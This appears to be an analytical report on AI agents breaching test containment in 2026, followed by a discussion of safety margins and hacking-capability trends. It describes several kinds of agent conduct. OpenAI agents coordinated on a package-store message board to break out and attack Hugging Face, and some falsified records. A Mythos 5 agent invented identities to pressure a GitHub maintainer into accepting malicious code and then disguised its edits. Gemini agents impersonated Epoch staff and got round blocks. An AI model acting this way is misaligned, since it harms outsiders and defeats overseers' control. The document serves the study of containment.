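OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in total. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small share used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been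 on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its classifiers.

The board let the agents keep and combine what they found. A credential one agent found was available to hundreds of others, even after that agent's run had ended. One agent became a coordinator and for a time sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked ruining their own attempts in order to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached some goals this way that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. If they are right, testers who judge a sandbox by what one agent can do will underestimate what it has to withstand,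 unless they also keep the agents apart.

The reviewers and OpenAI give different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were searching online for solutions to the test. The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt passes. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the exercise. They held back from submitting such flags because they expected the scorer to read the record of the run and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut.

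The published design of ExploitGym includes a check of that kind. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version did not, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, hundreds of them broke into another company to look for a way around the check.

The reviewers' explanation is more convincing, because many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. That does not entirely rule out OpenAI's explanation, since agents asked one another for material about the exercises on 8 July and later downloaded private archives of CyberGym, an older benchmark by the same university researchers.

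Both accounts agree that impossible tasks pushed the agents towards breaking out, much as missing or broken targets did in Anthropic's incidents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to take part, so the generous limits it set to measure the models' full ability also made a breakout more likely.

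The review's findings about numbers are firmer than its findings about motives. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read most of them, and they cannot rule out that the model misled them. At least 7% of the records contained small tests in which an agent had falsified part of what it appeared to do. OpenAI chose which dates the reviewers could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report, though the reviewers state that they disclosed any important removals. Their remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the review cannot settle the argument about the sandbox.

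### Was the sandbox good enough?

Many security specialists thought the precautions were inadequate. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that they were "insufficient for the model" and that a test like this belonged in an environment completely cut off from the internet. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, called OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents never needed a live package store. They could have asked a person, or a program outside the sandbox, to put the packages somewhere the agents could read but not change.

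Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could make this kind of escape if it had suitable tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes".

In its August report, OpenAI still describes the test environment as secure. It attributes the incident to unexpected coordination between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes through the network. It also refers to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

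These accounts are compatible on how the agents got out. A routine check of the settings would have revealed the way out in Irregular's environments, but not here, because the flaws were unknown. The critics explain why one unknown flaw was enough. The agents could reach a program that had an outside connection, and there was no independent control to stop them once they got through it. A designer can plan for a program to have a flaw without knowing which one. OpenAI accepts this when it concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and it has since removed the store from its research environment.

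OpenAI did not know about the next flaw when it resumed testing on 7 July, but that is a poor defence of its decision. By Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to either trust the package store or confine it too. It could say that it trusted the store until the outage, but not after 5 July, because agents had just spent nine days in control of it. OpenAI had good reason to expect another flaw, yet it restarted the hacking tests with a repaired copy of the same software.

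The agents' unexpected coordination explains the scale of the attack better than it explains the failure to prevent it. Their first notes were a fair surprise, and Willison can see how OpenAI might have missed a tiny subset of its training agents leaving messages in file names. But that excuse no longer held by 27 June, when responders identified the message board while the run was still going. OpenAI concedes that, with "the benefit of hindsight", "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but its staff had the main facts at the time. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, reports that after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, the company also received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

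OpenAI's first explanations made the incident look more isolated than it was. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 28 July the company said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. The report of 26 August described the internet access in May, the takeover in June, and the different internal model whose agents became administrators on 19 July. OpenAI was still investigating in July, which may explain some of the difference between the two accounts, but its employees had seen the May activity when it happened.

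OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so Keirstead was wrong to infer from the company's early statements that it had not been monitoring the environment at all. The alerts came late and concerned side effects of the agents' actions, such as a network scan or a crash. Even the best-timed of the three did not lead anyone to stop the run. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had concentrated it on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads like these. More alerts alone would not have fixed this, because somebody also had to treat an agent's interest in the package store as a reason to stop the test.

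The Stack concluded in July that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. It based this partly on a 1 July talk by an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, who warned that an overzealous agent might attack its surroundings and recommended putting each sandbox in its own small virtual machine. The August report makes the sandboxes look less sound. Two agents took full control of the virtual machines around them on 9 July, and OpenAI made small virtual machines compulsory for all workloads in this environment only after 20 July. Still, better sandboxes alone would probably not have prevented the attack, since agents had already reached the internet through the store on 8 July.

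The main disagreement is over how much the models' ability mattered. OpenAI treats the incident as a sign that models have outgrown older defences. If Ptacek is right, much weaker models would have sufficed, and the environment had been unsafe for a long time without anyone finding out. Jingxuan He, one of the creators of ExploitGym, said in an interview for Doan and Anderson's *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that models had cheated on the test before but had always stayed within the sandbox and the material provided. OpenAI's first known case of an agent leaving a stray file in the store is also recent. Both facts suggest, but only weakly, that the models changed, because a company that overlooked so much in May and June could also have overlooked earlier cases. Ptacek's claim would be fairly easy to test by running an older model in a copy of the July environment,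 with as many agents and the same impossible tasks, but with a simulated internet behind the package store.

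## What can go wrong when a test is connected to the internet on purpose?

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in these incidents, some testers deliberately connect their agents to the internet. An agent can then reach outsiders without an accidental opening or a breakout. Their safety depends on what the agent does with the connection and whether anyone is watching. In two such tests, in July and October 2026, agents tried to deceive real people and get into systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

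### Why testers allow it

Real attackers can look things up and download tools while they work, so a model tested without the internet may perform worse than it would in an attacker's hands. With this in mind, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, connected its hacking tests to the internet. It wanted conditions that "reflect what a capable human attacker could do" (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

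It also gives the more practical reason that the agents needed to download tools. Testers can meet that need more safely by installing the tools they are likely to need beforehand, or having a person fetch any that are missing.

Some tasks make little sense without live information. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (2024) describes a test modelled on requests from a forecasting start-up's clients, such as estimating how many people pay for a product or tracing a claim to its original source. Epoch AI, a research organisation, allows web search in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the problems are not public and that the rules permit looking up papers.

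Connecting a test to the internet puts outsiders at risk and can also distort the results. An agent may find the answer online instead of working it out, so the test may overstate the model's ability, whereas a sealed test may understate it. Websites also change, so two runs a few months apart are not quite the same test.

A weak agent can do little damage with an internet connection, but the same settings become dangerous as models improve. AISI says it had accepted this risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

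### The AI Security Institute's test in July 2026

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with one it already used. It tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. Each agent worked in a virtual machine separated from AISI's other systems but had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI says it already applies detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents in this hacking test had freer internet access than those in the others.

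AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Those rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The internet linked these runs much as the package store had linked OpenAI's runs.

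In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and edit code together. It researched the people who maintain the project, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. When the proposal was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code.

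AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. One member of the public opened the code, but suspected what it was and used an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the vigilance of people who were not part of the test and did not know it was taking place.

AISI's monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and soon found the proposed change on GitHub. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had on 19 July.

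Detection was slower, since the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, not monitoring designed for the test, and it depended on the agent choosing an unusual route. An agent that had approached the maintainer over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, four days before the activity began, had also given AISI a warning, though that case involved a breakout, whereas AISI's agents already had permission to be online.

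Faulty tasks again contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. However, AISI reports that agents in other runs behaved this way even with the instructions they needed, so the mistake explains only part of what happened. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI does not yet know how well the agent understood that the people were real, and it plans to have METR review the incident.

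AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the sandbox was there to protect AISI's own systems and did very little to restrict what agents could reach on the public internet. By the definition used here, containment failed even though isolation worked as AISI had designed it.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In the October case, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, set out to test whether agents would take unauthorised actions when their task was impossible, not how well they could hack. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the company asked the agents for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up.

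According to Trajectory Labs, the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) notes that Epoch AI could not independently confirm this. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* adds that the protections built into Google's developer service were switched on. Two conditions that made the earlier tests dangerous were missing: nobody had told these agents to break into anything or removed the safeguards.

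On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private FrontierMath records. (Punto Informatico puts the number of agents in the experiment at 80.) Epoch noticed and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid reports that in three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some under the names of real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy on the site. They also tried more than 200 times to reach the private records. Trajectory Labs learned of this only from the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. It had not asked permission to use the site and has since acknowledged the mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

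The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website, and the test network redirected the agents to it. On 23 October some agents identified the site as a copy and reached the real one. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, but an agent found another. Trajectory Labs then set up a proxy to prevent direct connections to Epoch, but an agent still obtained the site's public pages through another company's service.

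The restrictions did not all fail to the same degree, though news reports present them as failing one after another. With the copy and the blocked addresses, agents could still reach the real site and act on it. After the proxy was in place, the reported workaround gave the agent only pages that anyone could read. That is a much smaller problem for Epoch, but still a problem because the agent had involved a third organisation. All of these measures tried to block one destination while leaving the rest of the internet available.

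The agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, where they exchanged ways around the restrictions. OpenAI had published its account of the same weakness about two months earlier.

From 26 October, Epoch knowingly took part in further experiments with internet access. The agents made more than 65,000 requests to the decoy and again tried to attack the site and impersonate staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that nobody's private data was accessed in any of the three events.

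Trajectory Labs also ran agents in environments that had no network but contained a fake control that appeared to block a connection. The agents disabled it in all three complete runs. Because there was no connection behind the control, the agents stayed isolated while the researchers observed the behaviour they had set out to study. TecnoAndroid therefore misreads the result when it concludes that even full isolation did not stop the agents. Three runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they put no outsider at risk.

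Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026). It now recommends strict isolation for such experiments, even when they are unrelated to cybersecurity. That recommendation is right, but the company could have reached it on 21 October, when it knew what its agents had done and put them back online with a copy of the site.

The agents were told never to give up, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. FrontierMath's answers are also mostly private, so an agent looking for official ones had few legitimate places to look. Neither point excuses the inadequate containment, because the researchers had designed the task to tempt agents into breaking rules and had good reason to expect that some would.

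### Cheating is not the same as a containment failure

An agent cheats on a test when it gets its score by a method the designers did not intend, which makes the score wrong. Containment fails when the test affects outsiders. An agent that finds a benchmark's answers on a public web page has cheated, but nobody outside the test is worse off. Containment can also fail without cheating, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but refrained from submitting flags they had not earned.

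collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* analyses about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on an old, nearly abandoned German wiki. The researchers' best guess is that the agents had a timed task of looking things up, and that they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but the restriction failed. The agents cheated by pooling their answers, and because they did this on a stranger's website, the task also had effects outside its own environment. The researchers could not see the agents' private reasoning, and they are unsure whether the task was part of a test or of training.

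The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better scoring and secret answers protect the test's result, but they don't protect a software maintainer whom an agent is trying to manipulate. They may make matters worse, as in OpenAI's July tests, where the agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they expected a strict scorer.

Cheating can still lead to a containment failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a broad set of tools, and harm to others does not affect the score. AISI's exercise and Trajectory Labs' experiment closely fit these conditions. An agent in this situation can damage the score or the test equipment if the test is sealed, but with an internet connection it can look for a shortcut on other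 people's computers.

### Can a test stay realistic without the live internet?

For hacking tests, a simulated internet is a promising substitute. In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation that used a simulation to test for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models. A simulation can evidently elicit the kind of behaviour that AISI had seen on GitHub in July, without involving a real maintainer.

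The usual objection is that models may recognise a simulation and behave differently, and the agents in October did recognise the copy. A model might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better than usual because it suspects a test. Anthropic's replays with Mythos 5 suggest that such beliefs can matter less than one would expect, but the replays covered only one decision by one model, so testers still cannot assume that conduct in a simulation predicts conduct outside it. The objection is weaker when the aim is to measure ability, because an agent that keeps trying reveals what it can do whether or not it believes the target is real.

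Local copies work best when the designers know in advance what the agent will need. A hacking exercise may require a few hundred software packages and some documentation. But an agent tracing the source of a claim may need a page that nobody saved, in which case its score partly reflects the quality of the collection. The advantage of local copies is that the pages stay the same from one run to the next. They protect outsiders only if the network around them is closed, which it was not on 23 October.

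Testers who need live services can permit only a few of them. AISI is building such controls into its cyber ranges and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. But a list of permitted sites might well include GitHub, because many tools are stored there, and GitHub is where AISI's most serious case took place. The controls would also have to limit what an agent can do on a permitted site, such as by letting it download files but not create accounts or post. The wiki case is a reason not to rely on a read-only rule alone.

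Written limits on scope barely reduce a test's realism, since human security testers work under them too. They also define in advance what counts as a violation. But they do not block anything, and the evidence that models obey them is mixed, so they can supplement isolation but not replace it.

Testers can measure the value of a connection by running an exercise in a sealed environment, repeating it with a few closely watched live services, and comparing the scores. If the difference is small, there is little reason to put outsiders at risk. People are harder to replace than websites, because a test of whether an agent will manipulate someone needs somebody to manipulate. Volunteers or other AI models could play the part. Epoch's staff were in effect volunteers after 26 October, once they knew what to expect, but they could not consent for anyone else the agents might reach through the same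 connection.

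## How large is the safety margin of a test, and how would one calculate it?

The safety margin of a test is how much can go wrong, or how much stronger the model can be than expected, before the test harms outsiders. To measure it, testers can count the independent protections left, compare the model's ability with what the isolation can withstand, or compare the time it takes to detect a breach with the time the agent needs to do harm. A test can look safe by one measure and have no margin by another.

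### Counting protections

A count of protections should include only those that could prevent harm after all the others had failed, which excludes a log that staff read a week later. Anthropic's hacking tests had one such protection, the configuration of the environment, so a single mistake removed the whole margin.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target that fits this measure. The company says it designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself give an agent internet access. If the design works, any one component can fail without harming outsiders.

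A developer can list more layers of protection than would hold during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four, but adds that during research the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and depends heavily on security and sandboxing instead.

### How rare failures add up

A count also doesn't measure how often protections fail. Suppose each run independently has a probability q of harming an outsider. The probability that none of n runs causes harm is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

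Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, which makes q about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. At that rate, the probability of at least one affected run is about 4% in 1,000 runs, 35% in 10,000 and 99% in 100,000, a scale at which large developers test.

These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, because the six runs were not independent. Four of them used the same scenario and reached the same company. If those four count as one event, q halves and the percentages fall to 19% for 10,000 runs and 88% for 100,000. Even then, the events are not independent, since they all came from one misunderstanding about internet access.

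The average also combines sealed environments with faulty ones. The risk per run in the faulty environments must have been higher than one in 23,500, but how much higher is unknown. A developer planning 10,000 runs mostly needs to know whether its environment is faulty. For this kind of failure, the number of separately configured environments is a better n than the number of runs.

Dependence between runs doesn't change the average number of affected runs, which is 0.43 per 10,000 at the July rate. But it clusters them, so a developer may see none for a long time and then several at once. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. It is weak even if the runs are independent, because showing with 95% confidence that q is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the developer will probably have moved on to another model by then.

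The value of q is not constant either. In training, a model repeats many tasks and learns from what earns a reward. OpenAI found that some agents had been rewarded for solving tasks by tampering with systems outside the intended exercise, and that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind its July research model. When this happens, earlier runs raise the risk of later ones.

### When protections fail together

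Two protections that each fail 1% of the time would fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent. This lower failure rate is the usual reason for adding a second layer.

The 1% itself depends on maintenance. If a protection breaks once in 1,000 days on average and testers check it every 20 days, it is out of order about 1% of the time. With a check once a year, the figure is about 16%. (These numbers are invented.)

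Reliability engineers have long known that multiplying the two figures can be badly misleading. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that a shared cause of failure can undo the benefit of having a spare. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on this problem, starting with a 1975 American study of reactor safety.

The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a protection's failures that come from a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, gives the central assumption: when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails. If each of two protections fails with probability p, they fail together with a probability of about

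βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause defeats both protections, and the second is the probability that both fail separately. If p is 1% and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times what it would be if the protections were independent.

| Protections, each failing 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
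|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

Adding a third protection hardly helps in the last column, because the shared cause disables it too. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, lowering the figure for two protections to 0.02%. Testers with a limited budget may therefore gain more by giving the monitor its own accounts and network than by buying another monitor.

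The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause always disables every component. Nevertheless, according to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international standard IEC 61508 suggests a calculation based on this model for automatic safety equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear risk assessments mostly use more detailed models. These can distinguish a cause that disables two components from one that disables all of them, but they need more data on past failures.

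AI testers have no comparable failure records, so the β of one tenth used here is an assumption. The July incidents suggest it could be far too low. If every failure were like Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular, β would be 1 and adding a second protection would not reduce the risk.

### Why an agent is not like a worn-out valve

The formulas so far treat failure as random, like a valve that wears out at some rate regardless of the state of the other valves. But an agent tries one protection after another, learns from its failures, and concentrates on whichever looks weakest.

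Suppose testers think there is a 1% chance that their sandbox has a flaw the agent could find. That figure describes their uncertainty about the sandbox, not how often it will fail. If the flaw exists, the agent is likely to find it sooner or later; otherwise, every escape attempt will fail. Running the test 100 times therefore doesn't create 100 independent 1% risks. OpenAI makes a similar point when it warns that agents may find and abuse one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment.

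A model's ability can also be a common cause of failure across controls. An agent that defeats one control has shown skill and persistence, so it is more likely than an average agent to defeat the next one. *Risk Assessment* calls this positive dependence, where the failure of one component makes another more likely to fail. If the model is much stronger than the testers expected, they have overestimated all their protections.

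OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective, arguing that agents must then get past all of them "simultaneously". This is good advice, but an agent can also defeat the controls one at a time if nobody notices and repairs the earlier failures. In June and July, OpenAI's agents controlled the package store for nine days before staff took it offline. The company also warns that agents may attack the controls themselves, including those meant to detect the attack.

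Running agents in parallel adds attempts, and letting the agents share discoveries makes those attempts far more effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that a breakout needs three separate discoveries and that each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. With 1,000 agents that cannot communicate, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one breaks out.

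If the same 1,000 agents can pool what they find, only one of them needs to make each discovery. The chance that at least one agent makes a particular discovery is 1 − 0.99^1,000, which is above 99.99%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.99%, with no change to the model or the sandbox. Real discoveries may depend on one another, which would reduce the effect, but the example shows how letting agents share notes could matter more than a considerable improvement in the model.

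### The gap between ability and isolation

For an agent that searches, a sensible measure of the safety margin is R − A, where A is the model's true ability to break out and R is the level of ability at which the isolation fails.

Both A and R are hard to measure, and the errors in each can make the margin look larger than it is. Because tests set only a lower bound on A, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that security must exceed the demonstrated ability by an unknown amount. Tests of isolation set only an upper bound on R. A successful attack shows that R is no higher than the attacker's ability, while a failed attack may mean only that the attacker needed more time or a better idea. Subtracting the lower bound on A from the upper bound on R therefore gives the largest margin the test could have, but testers need to know the smallest.

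Barnett and Thiergart raise the further possibility that a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly. Its measured ability would then be too low, and the margin would look wider than it is. They describe this as a risk from future misaligned systems, and the 2026 incidents can all be explained without it.

In practice there is no common scale for A and R either. A model's score on a set of hacking exercises doesn't translate into its chance of defeating a particular sandbox. Red-teaming, in which testers attack their own defences, avoids the need for a scale if they use the model itself, because this tests the model directly against the defence. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes such tests with the company's strongest models and large amounts of computing power.

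The result is still a partial measure because it applies only to the models, effort and environment in the red-teaming exercise. A stronger model would need a new exercise. The exercise is itself hazardous, so it needs containment that doesn't depend on the defence under attack.

Some developers' safety policies have tried to allow for growth in ability with what Barnett and Thiergart call a "safety buffer". The developer looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and expects to see them well before the ability itself. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that the signs and the ability may appear together. A single discovery about how to prompt or equip a model could narrow or close that gap without any new training.

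### The time margin

Even after a breach, testers can avoid harm if they act fast enough:

time to detect + time to stop < time to cause harm

All three times have to be measured consistently. The time to detect starts at the breach and ends when a person or an automatic system identifies a problem. The time to stop includes deciding what to do, and the time to cause harm ends with the first damage to an outsider.

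In August OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November OpenAI added that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The whole process can therefore take about an hour, which would be too slow to stop an agent that could do harm in 40 minutes. The hour also starts only when the monitoring system detects the activity, which may be some time after the breach.

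Stopping the model may not end the effects of its actions. A malicious package it published stays online after the run ends, and a script it left on somebody else's server can keep running. The time to stop should therefore extend until these effects end, and some of them may be outside the testers' control.

The safety margin also depends heavily on what counts as harm. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the agents broke into an application belonging to a Modal customer before they reached Hugging Face's servers, so the margin for that customer was smaller.

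### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a developer plans a series of hacking tests and estimates a 2% chance of a breach during the series. Its monitor usually raises an alert 20 minutes after a breach. The person on duty takes 25 minutes to decide what to do, and shutting everything down takes another five, so the full response usually takes 50 minutes. The agent would need 180 minutes to harm an outsider, which leaves a margin of 130 minutes.

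But delays vary, and the developer estimates that the response would come too late in one breach out of ten. The chance of harm for the whole series is then 2% × 10%, or 0.2%.

Now suppose the monitor uses the same administrator accounts as the test environment, and that a fifth of breaches would disable it. Those breaches all lead to harm, as do a tenth of the others. The response now fails in 28% of breaches instead of 10%, and the chance of harm rises to 0.56%. The 130-minute margin is unchanged because it is based on a typical response time, which is a poor guide to the bad cases.

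Next the developer replaces the model with one that works four times as fast. The agent now needs 45 minutes to cause harm, and the usual response still takes 50. Nearly every breach would end in harm, so the chance of harm is close to 2%, about ten times the original figure, although the defences have not changed. If the new model is also twice as likely to break out, the chance is close to 4%.

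An automatic pause would restore some of the margin by removing the 25 minutes of deliberation. The response would then take 25 minutes, 20 fewer than the agent needs. However, false alarms would also stop runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has recommended such a pause for training, along with an alert to the person on call.

### What a safety case would have to prove

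Other industries put calculations like these into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a hacking test, the argument would have to show why a breach is unlikely, why it would probably not lead to harm, and what evidence supports each figure. Writing the argument down makes weak assumptions easier to find. For example, if it claims that two protections are independent, a reviewer can ask who configured them and which accounts they share.

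OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

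A safety case for containment during a capability evaluation has to be made before the test, without evidence that other AI safety cases often use. Barnett and Thiergart note that safety cases often assume a model which has not shown an ability in tests probably can't use it to do harm. Before the test, that evidence is missing. Anthropic says that developers test models before release "precisely because we don't yet know what" they can do. The safety case would have to rely on evidence from earlier models, with a generous allowance for improvement, or on isolation that would hold whatever the model's ability.

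Several of the figures needed for this calculation do not yet exist, at least in public. Nobody has measured β for the protections around AI tests, or how the chance of a successful breakout changes with more capable models, larger computing budgets and more communicating agents. Nobody has established an upper limit on any frontier model's hacking ability. Only a handful of incidents show how long an agent needs to harm an outsider, and developers have mostly tested their new monitors on breaches they already understood.

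Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Testers can switch off one protection at a time in a sealed copy of the environment and see whether the others still work, which would give a first estimate of how often they fail together. Unannounced drills with a harmless mock breach, including at night and at weekends, would measure detection and response. Running agents in a simulated internet could show how quickly harm might follow a breach. An upper limit on a model's ability is much harder to establish, and no number of failed attacks would be enough to do so.

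## How fast are models getting better at the attacks that containment must withstand?

A sandbox's safety margin shrinks as models improve. There are no figures on breakouts, so the best available guide to how fast it shrinks is models' progress at hacking in general. AISI, which has tracked this progress since 2023, estimated in early 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling about every five months. Two models that appeared that April were ahead of the trend.

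### Measuring ability by the length of a task

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model may take more or less time than the expert.

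To calculate a time horizon, AISI gives the model many separate exercises, such as analysing a compiled program or attacking a website. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security training, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the exercises and uses experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It uses the model's successes and failures to work out how long a task can be before the success rate drops below 80%.

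The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for models, which have trouble with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit makes old and new models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what new models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and recent models' results were still improving at that limit.

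### From eight months to less than five

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. At the revised rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate.

AISI made these estimates only three months apart, by fitting a curve to a small number of models, so a few strong new results could change the slope considerably. But the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

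In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

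More testing with the same exercises would not have settled it, because the longest takes an expert 12 hours. A model that can do 100-hour tasks would score about the same as one that can do 12-hour tasks. Without the token limit, success rates are already too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Other estimates of the earlier trend are similar. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons for software tasks in general have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a company that studies AI safety, puts the doubling time for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement makes a large error less likely, but the estimates use the same method and overlapping sets of models, so a weakness in the method would affect all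 of them. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so a doubling time depends partly on the test set-up.

### The 32-step network

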